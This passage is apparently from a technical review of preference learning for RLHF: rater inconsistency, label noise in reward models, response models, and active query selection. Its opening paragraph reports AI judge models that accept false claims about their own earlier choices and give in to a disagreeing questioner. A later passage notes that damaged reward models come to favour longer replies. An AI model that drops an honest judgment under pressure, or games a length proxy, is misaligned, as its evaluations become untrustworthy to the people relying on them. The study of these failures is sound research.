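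AI judges have related weaknesses. Wu told 15 language models from 2024 and 2025 that they had chosen the reply they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake. But DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 52% of the time when the conversation contained only its choice, compared with 1.5% when its reasons were included too. Models also tended to give in when the questioner disagreed with them; among the 13 with a valid test of this, the median model abandoned its choice in 91% of trials.

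### What flipped labels do to a reward model

Wu also deliberately flipped some labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models on the result. A simple calculation shows what to expect. If people prefer A with probability p and a share s of the labels are flipped at random, the observed probability is

(1 − s) × p + s × (1 − p).

With p = 0.9, the true difference in reward is ln 9, or about 2.2. Flipping 30% of the labels lowers the observed probability to 0.66 and the fitted difference to about 0.66. The fitted reward is still higher for A, but by much less.

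| Labels flipped | Fitted difference if p = 0.9 | Accuracy lost in Wu's smaller model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.20 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.52 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 1.05 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 |

Accuracy measures only whether the model ranks the two replies correctly, so it can stay high while the differences in reward shrink. Wu estimates that flipping 16% of the labels halved the average difference for a model with 86 million parameters, and that flipping 33% did so for one with 2 billion. A developer who looked only at accuracy could miss a considerable loss of information.

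Wu then had the damaged reward models pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and used a reward model trained on the original labels to score the chosen replies. The benefit of choosing among more replies shrank as the share of flipped labels grew. It disappeared at 50%, where the labels carry no information, but the damaged model's own scores, which had come to depend more on reply length, kept rising with the number of replies.

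Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in reward nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping them on the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. Wu expects choice blindness to affect close comparisons most, but the evidence for this comes from the AI judges.

These results concern labels that a researcher flipped, not labels that people got wrong. Participants in the human experiment missed 91% of the swaps, but this does not show whether real datasets come close to the 16% or 33% threshold.

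### Partial return and regret

A question can also be ambiguous about what the rater should judge. When a rater compares two short clips of behavior, "better" could refer to what happened in the clip or to the quality of the decisions. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare two response models, one for each reading.

The partial return model is the usual one, familiar from the backflipping robot: the rater tends to prefer the clip with the higher partial return, or sum of rewards. The regret model instead measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behavior. If actions have predictable results,

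regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end)),

where V* is the most reward anyone could still collect from that point. The probability of preferring clip 1 is a logistic function of clip 2's regret minus clip 1's.

Suppose a van loses 1 point with each step and starts five steps from the goal, so V*(start) = −5. In one clip, the van takes two steps towards the goal and has three left. In the other, it takes two steps away and has seven left.

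| Clip | Partial return | V*(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Away from the goal | −2 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The partial return model predicts an even split, while the regret model predicts that raters will choose the first clip 98% of the time. The models' predictions can also differ when luck is involved. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but buying the ticket was a bad decision. For such cases, Knox and colleagues define regret by each action's expected results, not its actual results.

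In a simple delivery game, regret predicted people's preferences better than partial return did, and reward functions learned with the regret model led to better behavior. Unlimited answers generated by the regret model are also provably enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, which the partial return model does not guarantee.

### Getting raters to fit the model

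In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit a response model, rather than look for a model that fits people, as designers usually do. They taught online participants the rewards in the delivery game, such as 50 points for reaching the destination and a loss of 50 for hitting a sheep. The researchers therefore knew the true reward function and could calculate which clip each model predicted participants would prefer.

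The experiments tested three interventions. The first displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, without telling participants to use these numbers. This is a proof of concept, since a real system doesn't know the true rewards. The second taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities and base their answers on it, with practice and feedback. The third changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", while the others read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

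The table shows how many answers agreed with an error-free version of each model.

| Intervention | Partial return: control | Partial return: intervention | Regret: control | Regret: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantities | 49% | 75% | 56% | 76% |
| Training | 54% | 76% | 69% | 75% |
| Training, then a different game | 60% | 86% | 73% | 73% |
| Rewording the question | 55% | 65% | 70% | 69% |

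Showing participants the quantities and training them both had clear effects in the original game. Training towards regret did not carry over to a new game with different rewards, perhaps because the participants were tired, as they reported more difficulty concentrating than those who had learned partial return. Rewording the question significantly increased agreement only with partial return. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to encourage one model significantly shifted answers towards another, so the effect of a new wording is hard to predict.

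The training and rewording experiments had only nine or ten people per group. Each person gave up to 50 answers, and the significance tests treated each answer as independent evidence. This can make the evidence look stronger than it is, as with the repeated answers in Boutilier's model. The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 people in the rewording experiment, mostly for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention.

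### Better measurement or trained answers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change only how people express a reward function, not the reward function itself. A clear question can improve measurement. If a designer wants to know which clip had the better immediate result, it makes sense to ask that instead of leaving raters to guess. In most comparisons, the interventions also led to learned reward functions that more often produced near-optimal behavior in the game.

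But raising people's agreement with a preference model doesn't always make their answers more useful for learning a reward function. Training people to use partial return raised their agreement with that model from 54% to 76%, yet the reward functions learned from their answers performed worse than those learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the right reward function with the partial return model.

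The training also told participants who learned partial return to ignore how well the van might do later, even if it was about to reach its goal. When the researchers asked how often they agreed with the rule, their average answer was 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), compared with 6.3 for the regret group. Some of the partial return group's answers probably reflected the rule they had learned and not their own opinion of the clips. This need not be harmful if the designer wants to know only the sum of the rewards, but calling those answers preferences would be misleading.

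The experiments can't show what would happen with people's own values, because the researchers supplied the reward function. Researchers could test this by training raters, fitting a reward function to their answers, and checking whether it predicts what they choose later without the training. If it does, the training has helped them express something they already wanted; otherwise, the system may have learned what the training taught them instead. This distinction is less clear when raters form their preferences while answering, since they may have no earlier preference to compare with. The designer's choice of question then partly determines which preference they form.

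Without training, people in these experiments gave answers that fit regret better than partial return. When that is the case, changing the response model seems better than training raters out of a reasonable way of judging.

### Rater state as a possible source of bias

Raters' answers could also depend on the conditions in which they work. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer replies that offer immediate emotional validation, but they have no results yet. Most of the evidence of such stress comes from content moderators, who repeatedly see violent or abusive material, and much less is known about people who compare chatbot replies.

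If a share f of answers comes from raters in such a state, and the state raises the probability of choosing a validating reply by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47% in favor of the validating reply, which adds about 0.12 to the fitted difference in reward. Collecting more answers under the same conditions would not remove this bias. If stress affects raters at the same company in similar ways, their answers also provide less evidence than the same number of independent answers would.

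Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters' preference for validation will grow as they see more distressing content. If answers stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis. Testing this requires companies' records of individual raters. The proposed pilot study would not use such records, but would examine three versions of one open model, from successive stages of training, on 200 prompts. It would check whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable and whether they change between stages, but many things besides the raters' state could cause a change. A controlled experiment could compare ratings made under neutral and stressful conditions, though Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that it would need ethical review because it could retraumatize participants.

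## Whether people give the same answer twice

Asking the same question again is the most direct way to check whether a rater has a settled preference. Surveys that collect preferences for AI systems rarely do this. The best evidence comes from studies that ask people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney.

### Response stability and model stability

Response stability is how often a rater gives the same answer to the same query. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, calculate it as

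response stability = times the rater gave their more frequent answer / times the rater saw the query.

Someone who picks patient A in 8 of 10 showings scores 0.8, and the other 20% count as changed answers. The lowest possible score is 0.5, but a person who tossed a coin each time would average about 0.62 over ten showings, because one side usually comes up more often by luck. Pure guessing therefore produces about 38% changed answers on average over ten showings, and about 34% over six.

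Response stability also does not depend on the order of the answers. A rater who picks A five times and then B five times scores 0.5, and so does one who alternates between A and B, though the first has probably changed their mind and the second may have no preference.

Model stability compares the rules that people seem to follow. Keswani and colleagues fit one model to a rater's answers from one session and another to the answers from a different session. Each model gives every feature of a patient a weight. Both models then predict the rater's choice in 10,000 new, random comparisons:

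model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the models agree on 90% of the comparisons and chance alone would produce 50%, model stability is 0.8. If they agree no more often than chance, it is 0.

A rater can have one kind of stability without the other. Suppose patients differ only in how many years of life they would gain and how long they have waited. In the repeated query, patient A is ahead on both. On Monday a rater considers only life gained, and on Friday only waiting time. The rater picks A both days, so response stability is perfect. But in random comparisons, the patient who would gain more has waited longer only half the time, so Monday's and Friday's models agree no more often than chance.

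Another rater always counts a year of life gained the same as a year of waiting. In the repeated query, patient A would gain five more years of life than patient B, and B has waited five years longer. The rater sees a tie and picks differently each time, so response stability is low even though the rule never changed. Models fitted to enough of the rater's other answers would still agree with each other on almost every query.

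### Ten sessions in two weeks

For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran two studies, inviting people to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 comparisons between two patients. Six comparisons, three meant to be easy and three controversial, appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers varied which patient was on the left and the order of the features to make repeats harder to recognize.

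The first study recruited 30 people and analyzed the 19 who gave at least 300 answers. The second recruited 82 and analyzed 52. Keswani and colleagues later described the participant pools as smaller than 50, which is true only of the first study. On the controversial comparisons, people changed their answers about 10–18% of the time on average. The spread between people was about 14 to 15 percentage points, so some hardly ever changed an answer and others changed many.

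Misclicks probably explain little of this. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials for any repeated comparison. This step would not have caught careless reading, though. People changed their answers more often on comparisons that they found difficult or took longer to answer.

People also change their answers to other moral questions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people to rate six dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, then to rate them again 6–8 days later. Depending on the dilemma, 8–20% of people crossed the midpoint of the seven-point scale. Those who crossed it moved by 3.6 points on average, so these were typically not small shifts around a neutral answer.

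### A larger study of the same choice

Keswani and colleagues repeated the kidney experiment with more people and up to five sessions. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks. Of those, 404 completed at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. The results cover the 404, who may be more conscientious than the people who dropped out.

Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes, with an average of 45 hours between sessions. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the transplant. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the layout randomized each time, so each person saw each one six to ten times.

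Two of the six comparisons were easy. In one of these, patient A would gain 15 years of life and patient B would gain 10, but B was better on the other seven features. In two other comparisons, each patient was better on two features. In one of these, one patient was obese and had no children, while the other had a normal weight and three children, but also two past crimes and a drink a day. In the last two comparisons, each patient was better on four features.

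Participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison, and significantly less often on the two easy ones. Guessing would produce changes 34–38% of the time in this design, so on the least stable comparison, participants changed their answers more than half as often as they would have by guessing.

The researchers fitted feature weights to each person's other answers and used those weights to score the two patients in a comparison. They treated the comparison as more difficult for that person when the scores were closer. Responses were less stable for more difficult comparisons and among people who spread their attention over more features. People who took longer to answer also gave less stable responses, but this association was weaker.

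Keswani and colleagues argue from these associations that the changes are not just "random noise". But under the Bradley–Terry model, answers change 6% of the time when the reward difference is 2.75 and 20% of the time when it is 1.39, so one fixed reward function could produce the whole range of rates. The association may also be partly a result of how difficulty is measured. A person who answers erratically gets small fitted weights on every feature, which makes every comparison look difficult for that person.

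Models fitted to two sessions agreed less the further apart in time the sessions were, which is better evidence of real change. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but random errors alone should make neighboring sessions disagree as much as distant ones.

### Simpler rules, reflection, fatigue or chance

Keswani and colleagues looked for different patterns of change by splitting participants at the median of each kind of stability. This method always labels about half of them unstable, however small the differences between participants are.

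| Answers to repeated queries | Models across sessions | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and on fewer as time went on |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then also relied on fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, with shifting weights |

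About a quarter of the participants had one kind of stability without the other, but the two measures are closely related, with a correlation of 0.65. The correlation may be partly due to each model estimating eight weights from only 60 answers. If a rater answers inconsistently, the estimates will differ between sessions even if the rater's true weights stay the same. Some of the 153 people in the last row may therefore have had a fixed rule and a lot of random error.

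Keswani and colleagues also report that the weights in this last group moved further from where they started as the sessions went on, with a correlation of 0.74. Some upward trend is guaranteed, because their measure adds up the changes between sessions and can never go down. The comparison with the other groups, whose weights shifted less, is more informative.

The researchers propose several explanations for these patterns. People with stable answers came to rely more on the feature they already considered most important, perhaps because they were tired and took a shortcut, or because making many choices helped them work out what mattered to them. People whose answers were unstable but whose models were stable may find close cases hard because they weigh many features each time. People whose answers and models were both unstable answered faster than this group, perhaps because they deliberated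 less. They may also have treated each case separately without trying to be consistent, or may not yet have formed clear preferences.

A designer often can't tell these explanations apart from choices alone. Suppose a rater considers life gained, children and waiting time on Monday, but only life gained on Friday. The rater's Friday choices would be the same whether the rater was tired or had concluded that only life gained should count. But the designer would probably want to follow Monday's rule in the first case and Friday's in the second. Keswani and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices and recommend asking people for their reasons.

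The people who completed all five sessions reported how they had decided. Those with stable answers relied on few features but rated more of them as important. This fits taking a shortcut better than deliberately choosing a simpler rule, but the difference between the groups was borderline (p = 0.05). The groups did not differ significantly in how well their feature rankings or descriptions of their strategy matched their choices.

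Comparing repeats within a session to repeats between sessions could also help separate random error from real change. If a rater's answers differ as often after 20 minutes as after a week, the differences are probably random error. If the answers are consistent within each session but not between sessions, the rater's preferences or mood more likely changed. The 6–20% figure pools both kinds of repeat.

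### What instability does to predictions

Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict each person's choices. When they trained a separate Bradley–Terry network for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. When they trained one GPT-2 language model on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, but that model made more errors than the separate networks in every group.

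A model's error rate can be higher because a rater answers inconsistently, even if their preferences have not changed. If a rater picks their usual answer 80% of the time, even a perfect model will be wrong 20% of the time. The researchers therefore also trained each person's model on one session and tested it on later ones. The error rate should grow over those sessions if the person's preferences have changed lastingly, but stay constant if the errors are random. For people who were unstable on both measures, it grew significantly when the model was trained on the first, third or fourth session, but the increase was not quite significant for the second (p = 0.06). The increases were smaller in the other groups.

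Such errors matter even more when a system uses earlier answers to choose its next query. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) found in simulations that choosing queries this way can still work if the instability in people's answers is relatively small.

### Repeat judgments of chatbot replies

There is much less evidence of this kind about language models. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two replies to each of several questions from their own ChatGPT history. One reply in each pair drew on personal memories they had supplied. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68% of cases.

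This looks worse than the kidney results, but the two studies count differently. Suppose a rater picks their favorite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two answers then match with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

So the same rater could show 20% changed answers in the kidney study and 32% mismatches here. By this rough conversion, the chatbot comparisons were about as unstable as the hardest kidney comparisons.

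Some mismatches were also probably not reversals. Raters could call two replies "about the same", and a move from a preference to a tie counted as a mismatch. In the main dataset, 18% of judgments were ties. If ties were equally common among the second answers, only about 14% of people's choices would have flipped from one reply to the other.

| First answer | Same reply preferred after three days |
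|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

Strong preferences seem to have been more stable, as one would expect, but with so few answers the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless used only strong preferences to train and test their reward model. This gives cleaner data, but the model learns nothing from close comparisons.

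*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a test in which raters scored how similar two replies were, then scored them again after a long delay with the order reversed. They gave the same overall score in 16 of 24 cases. The average change was 0.33 points on a five-point scale, so the other eight scores each moved by one point. The raters were judging similarity rather than stating a preference, so this shows only that people can apply a scale fairly consistently to such texts. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms, but these mostly involved similar items rather than exact repeats.

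How often raters agree with themselves also affects how we interpret disagreement between them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), different raters agreed 72% of the time on which of two summaries was better. This figure could come from raters with identical preferences who each independently pick the better summary 83% of the time, or from raters with different but perfectly stable tastes. We could only tell how much of the disagreement comes from taste by asking the same raters the same questions again.

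*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes monitoring raters by showing them the same comparison twice, since someone who labels at random will give the same answer only half the time. The check can miss raters who remember their first answer. If the options appear in the same order both times, it can also miss raters who always click the same side.

### Whether asking causes the change

Neither kidney study can show whether the questions themselves changed people's answers. Everyone who completed five sessions in the larger study had answered 300 comparisons, so time, practice, tiredness and any effect of the questions increased together.

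Researchers could test whether earlier queries change people's later answers by varying those queries. They could randomly assign some people to answer the six repeated comparisons on the first and last days only, and others to answer 60 comparisons in every session. If the second group's answers changed more, the extra questions would be the likely cause. A third group could receive comparisons that always set children against life gained. If this group ended up weighting children differently from people who had answered a random mix, that would show the choice of queries matters as well as their number.

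Keswani and colleagues have published their data, which might already allow a partial test. They generated most of the comparisons at random. If different people saw different ones, a researcher could check whether the answer to a repeated comparison depends on what came just before it.

Some experiments have varied the feedback people receive between questions, but not the queries themselves. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Chan and colleagues in which people's kidney decisions varied with the kind of feedback they received and who it came from. Wu cites an experiment in which researchers secretly reversed people's stated political attitudes, which shifted how they intended to vote.

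## Choosing the next query from earlier answers

The kidney studies repeated a few fixed comparisons and drew most of the others at random. Many preference-learning systems instead choose each query based on the rater's earlier answers, to learn more from fewer queries. In this practice, called active query selection, each answer changes both the estimated reward function and the next query.

### Scoring a query by its expected information

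The procedure is a loop. The system keeps a probability for each candidate reward function. It scores the available queries by how much information their answers should provide, asks the one with the highest score, updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule and starts again. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use this score:

information gain = H(answer | query) − average over ω of H(answer | query, ω)

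ω is a candidate reward function, and the average weights each candidate by its current probability. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and is 0 for a certain answer and 1 for an even choice between two. H(answer | query) is the system's uncertainty about what the rater will say. The average is the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew the reward function, so it measures how unsure the rater is. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes information gain as standard for preference learning.

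Suppose a rater cares mainly about one quality in a chatbot's replies, which could be accuracy, brevity or warmth. The system gives each possibility a probability of one third and has two queries to choose from.

- The accuracy query offers an accurate reply and a less accurate one that is brief and warm. A rater who wants accuracy picks the accurate reply 90% of the time, and the other two kinds of rater pick it 10% of the time.
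- The style query offers a brief reply and a warm one, equally accurate. A rater who wants brevity picks the brief reply 90% of the time, one who wants warmth picks it 10% of the time, and one who wants accuracy picks it half the time.

| Query | System's uncertainty (bits) | Rater's average uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Style | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

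The system asks the accuracy query. If it had looked for the least predictable answer, it would have asked the style query, whose answer is unpredictable partly because one kind of rater doesn't care. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, warn that a system that ignores the rater's uncertainty will favor queries with noisy answers. In their simulations, with a million candidate reward functions, choosing queries by information gain clearly beat choosing them at random. The advantage grew over time, probably because a random query rarely reduces the little uncertainty that is left. However, the simulated rater answered exactly as the system's response model assumed.

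Bıyık and colleagues look only one query ahead. This is less risky than in Boutilier's example, where no single answer could change the decision. Their method seeks information, and an answer can provide that without changing any decision. They prove that choosing queries one at a time yields at least 95% of the information from the best possible sequence, if the system asks about three times as many queries as that sequence contains. The proof relies on each answer adding less information when the system already has others. This holds if answers are conditionally independent but can fail otherwise.

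### What a misleading answer costs

If the rater wants accuracy but picks the brief, warm reply by mistake, the probability of "accuracy" falls from 33% to 5%, and "brevity" and "warmth" rise to 47% each. The style query then has the higher information gain, at 0.50 bits against 0.12, so the system asks it next.

This rater is equally likely to give either answer to the style query, and either answer leaves the probability of "accuracy" at exactly 5%. The system then asks the style query again, because that query still has the higher information gain. The accuracy query is more likely to correct the mistake, but the mistake has lowered that query's score. A system that chose between the two queries at random would ask the accuracy query half the time.

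The table gives the average probability of "accuracy" after two more queries, if both systems begin with the accuracy query.

| First answer | Active selection | Random queries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96% | 90% |
| Misleading | 8% | 34% |

If the first answer misleads 10% of the time, as the system assumes, active selection is slightly better for this rater, averaging 87% against 85% for random queries. Random queries do better once the first answer misleads more than about 17% of the time. In the larger kidney study, people changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Conflicting answers to the style query gradually raise the probability of "accuracy" again, but people use active selection when they can ask only a few queries, so the recovery may come too late.

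### Simulated raters who change their minds

In a 2024 study that simulated moral choices, Keswani and colleagues argue that active selection relies on three assumptions: preferences are stable and do not depend on the order of the queries, the learner's class of models can represent how the person decides, and answers contain limited noise.

The researchers compared random queries with two active methods. One fits a dividing line between the answers so far and asks about the comparison closest to it, where the current model's prediction is least certain. The other is Bayesian and chooses queries by information gain. In the main tests, each simulated person scored options by a weighted sum of their features and answered up to 50 comparisons. The researchers measured how well the learned weights predicted the person's choices in 1,000 new comparisons, averaging over 50 simulated people.

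Each person's weights changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Some people kept only their most important feature, some kept a random one, some went from one feature to all of them, and some switched to entirely new weights. Before the change, both active methods always beat random queries. Afterwards, the results depended mostly on the number of features and when the weights changed.

With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered well after people's preferences changed. When people began to consider only their most important feature after 10 comparisons, the method overtook random queries within another 10. When they switched to entirely new weights, it needed up to 20 more comparisons to do so. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods often did no better than random queries, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the session.

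All three methods learned from every answer, including the outdated ones, so the difference came from how they chose queries. Keswani and colleagues attribute the difference to the active methods' dependence on earlier answers. The outdated answers may also have done more harm because the active methods had chosen those queries to estimate the old weights precisely.

These simulations test only part of the assumption that preferences are stable. The weights changed at a set time regardless of what the system had asked, so the results don't show what happens when the order of the queries causes the change.

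Active selection also lost much of its advantage when the learner used the wrong class of models, such as a weighted sum for simulated people who decided by if-then rules. In that case, the Bayesian method was only marginally better than random queries after 30 comparisons when there were many features, and both active methods were similar to or worse than random queries when there were few.

The effect of noise depended on where it arose. When the researchers added random error to the difference in value between two options, the Bayesian method still beat random queries, even with a lot of error. When they instead redrew the person's weights around a fixed average for each comparison, active selection had almost no advantage. This is likely because a system can reduce the effect of the first kind of error by offering options that are further apart. This doesn't work when the weights are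 redrawn, because doubling every difference between the options doubles both the error and the difference in value.

Keswani and colleagues suggest discarding the earliest answers or giving them less weight, but a designer would need to know in advance that the early answers are unreliable.

### Random queries for language models

Active selection can also fail to help when answers are consistent. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models with up to 7 billion parameters by direct preference optimization, which adjusts a chatbot from comparisons without a separate reward model. Active selection did not consistently increase how often AI judges preferred the trained model's replies, and each round took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that fresh replies from a capable model are already varied enough to learn from.

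Their method did help in one fragile case. When they trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, random selection sometimes ruined the model, and its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 10 to 12 points with two of the judges. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed.

The method they tested picks prompts for which the chatbot's replies are most uncertain, then the pairs of replies with the largest predicted difference in reward. It does not maximize information gain. A large predicted difference makes the answer easier to predict, so these pairs may not be the most informative. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a different active method consistently beat its baselines when training reward models on a public Anthropic dataset. The labels in that dataset were fixed before the experiment, so the choice of queries could not affect how anyone answered.

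### Easy questions and hard questions

Raters make more mistakes on some queries than on others, so a system that chooses its queries also affects how noisy the answers are. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that could reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 meters per second. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would eliminate half the possibilities if the answer were reliable, but the user couldn't see the difference, so the answer would be close to random.

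An earlier method called volume removal tends to produce such questions. It picks the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate reward functions, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score by that measure. Asking about identical options has an information gain of zero, because the rater is as uncertain about the answer as the system is.

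They compared the two methods with 15 people who judged simulated driving and throwing and 12 who judged a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behavior learned from those questions. Participants had first ranked the task's features to encourage consistent answers, so the study provides little evidence about people with unsettled preferences. The information-gain method also depends on an accurate model of which questions people find hard.

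Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They consider a doctor who must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient costs c, and failing to treat a sick one costs 1 − c. If a patient has probability q of having a heart attack, then

expected benefit of treating = (1 − c) × q − c × (1 − q) = q − c

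so the doctor should treat whenever q is at least c. An observer who knows q for each patient can work out c from the decisions. If the doctor treats patients at 25% and 40% but not at 10% and 15%, then c lies between 0.15 and 0.25. But if every patient is either certainly ill or certainly healthy, every doctor makes the same decisions, and no number of them reveals c.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an observer can find c to within ε from

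m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If q is spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738.

The two results are mostly compatible. A decision can be uncertain because the facts are unclear, even when the person knows what to do given those facts. Suppose a doctor's threshold c is either 0.2 or 0.4. A patient with q = 0.3 is an uncertain case, but the doctor has a clear answer under either threshold, and the two answers differ. Bıyık and colleagues also want questions like this, whose answers are hard for the system to predict but easy for the person to give.

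The conflict appears when the candidates are close together. If c is either 0.29 or 0.31, only cases near 0.3 can distinguish the two values, and a doctor with either threshold would find those cases nearly balanced. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor still applies the threshold without random error, so one decision provides a full bit of information. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the doctor's answer would be nearly random.

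| Possible values of c | Information at q = 0.3, no random error | Information at q = 0.3, Bradley–Terry model with 20 × (q − c) as the difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or 0.4 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| 0.29 or 0.31 | 1 bit | 0.007 bits |

A system can therefore start with easy questions, but it needs closer comparisons to make its estimate more precise. How much those comparisons help depends on how reliably the person answers them. Laidlaw and Russell also study decisions that an observer watches, not queries that a system chooses, so their result isn't a recommendation to ask people difficult questions.

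Making two options more different doesn't always make the choice easier. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, use a response model in which answers are unreliable both when the options are nearly identical and when they have almost nothing in common. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) lets the reliability vary by feature as well as by query. If the robot sets a feature's reliability to zero, it assumes before asking that the person will ignore that feature. If the person does consider it, the robot will attribute the feature's influence to something else.

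### Questions about what the rater has just experienced

The same question can also be easier at one time than at another. Someone can compare two summer temperatures more easily in summer than in winter. Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, build this into a model of a home heating system. The system asks, for example, what saving on electricity would make it acceptable to raise the temperature by one degree for an hour. The standard deviation of the error in the answer is

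σ = a + b × [ d(x₀, x₁) + min over i of (1 + δ)^(t − i) × (d(x₀, xᵢ) + d(x₁, xᵢ)) ]

where x₀ and x₁ are the two conditions in the question, xᵢ is the condition of the house at an earlier or current time i, t is the present and d is the distance between conditions. The factor (1 + δ)^(t − i) makes older experience count for less. If only indoor temperature matters and a and b are both 0.05, comparing 20°C with 22°C in a house at 21°C gives σ = 0.05 + 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.25. If the house has always been at 15°C, σ is 0.75. A similar formula determines how much effort the question costs the user.

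The system controls the temperature, so its actions affect how well the user can answer. Perrault and Boutilier show why it has to plan its actions and queries together. In their example, exactly one of 100 conditions gives the user 10 points an hour, and the system has no information about which one. It can query the user only in a special condition, and moving there loses 5 points. A system that plans only its heating has no reason to move there, so it never queries the user and averages 0.1 points an hour by guessing. A system that plans both together gives up the 5 points, queries the user, and then earns 10 points an hour.

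Like Boutilier's earlier model, theirs can be written as a POMDP in which the user's reward function never changes. Only the accuracy and cost of the user's answers depend on recent experience.

Perrault and Boutilier tested a simpler system with simulated users and real weather data from Austin, Texas. Each hour, it considered one question about the conditions its two best actions would produce.

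| When the system asked | Total reward over 1,000 hours, less the cost of questions | The same, with later rewards counting less |
|---|---|---|
| When the expected benefit exceeded the cost | 892 | 64.6 |
| Every hour for the first 200 hours | 861 | 55.0 |
| Every hour | 664 | 48.0 |
| Never, with heating and cooling off | 514 | 57.3 |

The selective system asked about 180 questions on average. In a longer test that went from winter to summer and back, the system asked more questions when summer began but not when winter returned, because it had already learned about winter. The systems that had used up their questions did badly in summer, although the users' underlying preferences had not changed.

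*Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses recent experience more directly by having people compare each new option with the one they have just tried. They can also say that they notice no difference.

### Forgetting what no longer predicts the answers

Recent methods often still assume fixed preferences. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) assumes a single true utility function and error-free answers, and *Preference Construction* (2025) leaves evolving preferences to future work.

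Other methods try to track a preference as it changes. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that learns which aspects of a product a user wants in a summary of its reviews. When a simulated user's interest moved from one aspect to another, the system's estimates changed after a delay. A version that varied its selections at random recovered better than one that did not, apparently because it was less likely to keep showing aspects the user no longer wanted.

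*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes a method for forgetting selectively. The system chooses one of several chatbot replies to show a user, who then rates it, rather than choosing a pair of replies to compare. Such systems usually only become more certain with each rating. A common remedy is to forget all old ratings at the same rate. But someone who starts to prefer longer answers probably still wants accurate ones, and uniform forgetting discards what the system learned about accuracy as well as length.

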